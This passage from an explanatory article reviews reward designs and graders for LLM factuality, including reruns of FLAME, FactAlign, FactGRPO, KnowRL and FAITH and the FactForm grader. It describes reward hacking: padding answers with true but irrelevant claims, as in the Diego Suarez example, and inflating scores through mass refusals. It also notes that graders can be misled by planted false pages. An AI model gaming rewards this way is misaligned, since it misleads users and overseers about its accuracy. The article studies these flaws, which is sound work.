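| Padded response after the relevance filter | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Scoring coverage keeps the one-claim response from getting the highest score, but without a relevance filter it raises the reward for padding from 0.15 to 0.35. A developer who wants detailed answers therefore needs both the coverage score and the filter.

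Each correction has drawbacks. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared an automatic relevance filter with the judgment of two human annotators. Where the annotators agreed with each other, 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. Measuring coverage requires choosing K, and the researchers found that changing K within the range that different groups of models would suggest moved the F1 score of the same responses by more than 0.1.

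### Five factuality methods under one test

Amatya and colleagues reran five published methods that train language models to be more factual. The methods' developers had used different models, data and tests, so the published gains were not comparable.

- FLAME ranks pairs of responses by precision and trains on the preferred ones.
- FactAlign labels whole responses and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable, using claim-level checks.
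- FactGRPO uses a claim-level reward in reinforcement learning, with a small bonus for relevance.
- KnowRL rewards correct short answers and also gives credit for abstaining.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, includes that estimate in the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly.

The researchers first tried to reproduce each method's results in its original setting, and none reproduced in full. FLAME made biographies more accurate, but the researchers could not reproduce the finding that it does so without reducing helpfulness. It won 37.7% of comparisons with ordinary training, while the published figure was 51.2%.

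A rerun reproduced KnowRL's published gain, but the gain came from how the test counted refusals. The test measured accuracy only on the questions the model attempted. Over 500 questions, that accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, while refusals rose from 10% to 93% and correct answers fell from nine to two.

Next, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of the five methods and ran the same tests on each resulting model. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA and results for about 490 biographies.

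| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision after relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method gave a substantial improvement. FAITH had the highest precision because it answered biography requests with about three words, and its coverage was close to zero. FactGRPO had one small but statistically significant gain of 0.017 in the relevance-filtered F1 score for biographies. It was no longer significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23.

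On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, FactGRPO answered 5.2% of questions correctly, compared with 3.4% for the untrained model. But it also attempted far more questions, and the share it got wrong rose from about 15% to 53%, which is a much worse result by the standards of the previous section.

The rewards had little to do with these changes. Every method except FactAlign first trains the model to imitate example answers, then applies its reward or preference training. The imitation stage alone cut FactGRPO's TruthfulQA accuracy to 23.6% and FAITH's biographies to three words. On the short-answer tests, the second stage changed no method's accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

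The methods may still work, because the researchers trained each one only once, on one fairly small model, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, 11% of the published number, which is too few to refute its developers' reported rise in biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1%. The comparison does show that the published gains are hard to obtain with a modest budget.

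### Rewards that disagree

If all five rewards measured factual accuracy, they should give their highest scores to roughly the same responses. Amatya and colleagues scored the methods' responses with every method's reward, leaving out FAITH's responses because they were too short to compare. Only two rewards, FactAlign's and FactGRPO's, gave clearly higher scores to responses from the model trained with that reward than to the untrained model's. FactGRPO's did so only because the other models' responses failed its formatting check.

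FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's responses above FLAME's own. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards did the opposite, though FLAME wasn't significantly better on any test. The researchers conclude that the rewards respond to length, format or brevity more than to facts. Some disagreement was inevitable, because KnowRL and FAITH built their rewards for short answers. KnowRL's reward, for example, looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which doesn't work for a general question.

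The main term in FactGRPO's reward is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of true claims in a response and T is the total number of claims. The added 1 prevents division by zero when a response has no claims, but it also favours longer answers even when they are no more accurate. Three true claims out of three score 0.75, while nine out of nine score 0.90. The reward also includes a relevance bonus of at most 0.1, which a response gets only if an LLM judge prefers it to a reference response.

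When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with this method replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named several famous ones. This response scored 0.93 on the main term. A plain "I don't know" would have scored 0 because it contains no claims, and a biography with 10 true claims out of 20 would have scored 0.48. The example comes from a run without the relevance bonus, but even the full bonus would have raised the half-true biography's score only to 0.58.

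For every method except FAITH, whose answers were very short, between 36% and 46% of the biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual requests.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a flaw in its reward. FactGRPO's reward did rise with the number of irrelevant claims, but 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained them, the bottom of the range, so there is no sign that training on this reward increased the padding. Longer training could still increase it. The average reward barely rose over the 400 steps, which suggests that the policy hadn't yet learned to exploit anything.

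### When the evidence is missing

Most claim-level rewards treat a true claim without evidence the same as a false one. In the human audit, VeriScore, the program that scored the long answers, was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it often penalised true claims. A policy trained on such scores could raise its reward by sticking to facts that are easy to look up.

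The choice of source mattered more than the training method. Checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the untrained model's precision, the share of its claims that the source supported, from 35.1% to 14.0%. It also changed the ranking, moving FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

Checking each sentence lets a grader give credit more precisely. In the invented sky response, a score for the whole answer rewards or penalises all four claims together, whereas FactAlign's sentence labels would be positive for the three about light and negative for the one about the ocean. When the researchers tested the model that FactAlign's developers had released, it made 12.0 unsupported claims per response, down from its starting model's 14.7, and 32.4 supported ones, up from 30.5.

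It isn't clear how much the sentence labels contributed to the improvement. When the researchers trained a smaller model without the general-purpose preference data that the developers had mixed in, its F1 score fell by 2.6 points. The developers had also seen a slight fall without that data, so the improvement apparently depended on it as well as on the labels.

### Adding fact checks to other scores

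A grader can also keep an ordinary reward model and adjust its score based on fact checks, as RewardAgent does. In the first section's invented example, the emphatic ocean answer scored 1.79 and the hedged correct answer scored 1.30. Suppose a combined grader adds 0.5 if the evidence supports an answer, subtracts 0.5 if the evidence contradicts it, and leaves the score unchanged if it finds no evidence.

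| Evidence found | Ocean answer, emphatic | Scattering answer, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| A page on light scattering | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| None | 1.79 | 1.30 |
| A page that repeats the ocean story | 2.29 | 0.80 |

The grader scores the correct answer higher when it has good evidence, but reverts to rewarding confident wording when it has none. A misleading page is worse than no check, raising the false answer's chance of being preferred from 62% to 82%. Giving the fact check more weight corrects more of the reward model's mistakes but also increases the influence of bad evidence.

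Feng and colleagues built FactForm, a grader for short answers that uses an answer key, then retrieved facts, then the judge's own knowledge. An answer that matches the key gets 1. For other answers, the judge consults a note on the facts, which a language model has written from Wikipedia passages. The search for these passages uses only the question, so a false answer can't bias the search towards pages that seem to confirm it. The answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note neither supports nor contradicts the answer, the judge uses its own knowledge and gives 0.75 if it rates the answer correct, 0.5 if uncertain and 0 if wrong.

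A serious false statement about the point in question cuts the result to a quarter. The final score is

```
score = 0.9 × result + 0.1 × h
```

where h is the judge's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.

The researchers compared FactForm with eight other graders on 998 new answers, and had annotators check 400 of them without seeing the key. The best of the other graders was an LLM judge that was given only the key and marked each answer right or wrong. Correct answers lost an average of 0.082 points under FactForm and 0.198 under that judge. Wrong answers received an average of 0.073 points under FactForm and 0.027 under the judge. FactForm thus gave credit to many correct answers that were missing from the key, but it was somewhat more lenient with wrong ones.

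The retrieved facts account for part of the improvement. Without them, the average of FactForm's two kinds of error rose from 0.077 to 0.087, which was still below the other judge's 0.112, so the fixed order of questions and the judge's own knowledge must also have helped. The advantage also depended on the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra in place of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's average error was no longer lower than that of the judges that saw only the key.

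FactForm depends on the note being right. If the note repeated the ocean story, the ocean answer would get a result of 1, and its final score would be 0.92 even with h at only 0.2. The check for serious false statements could reduce that to about 0.25, but only if the judge recognised the error despite the note. Feng and colleagues found that a loosely worded note could get a wrong answer accepted, and they warn that someone could plant false statements in the pages the search retrieves.

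Retrieval isn't always worth the risk. On answers that matched the key, the judge that saw only the key made fewer errors than FactForm and cost about a quarter as much per answer. When the key is complete and current, a developer would do better to use retrieval only for answers that don't match it.
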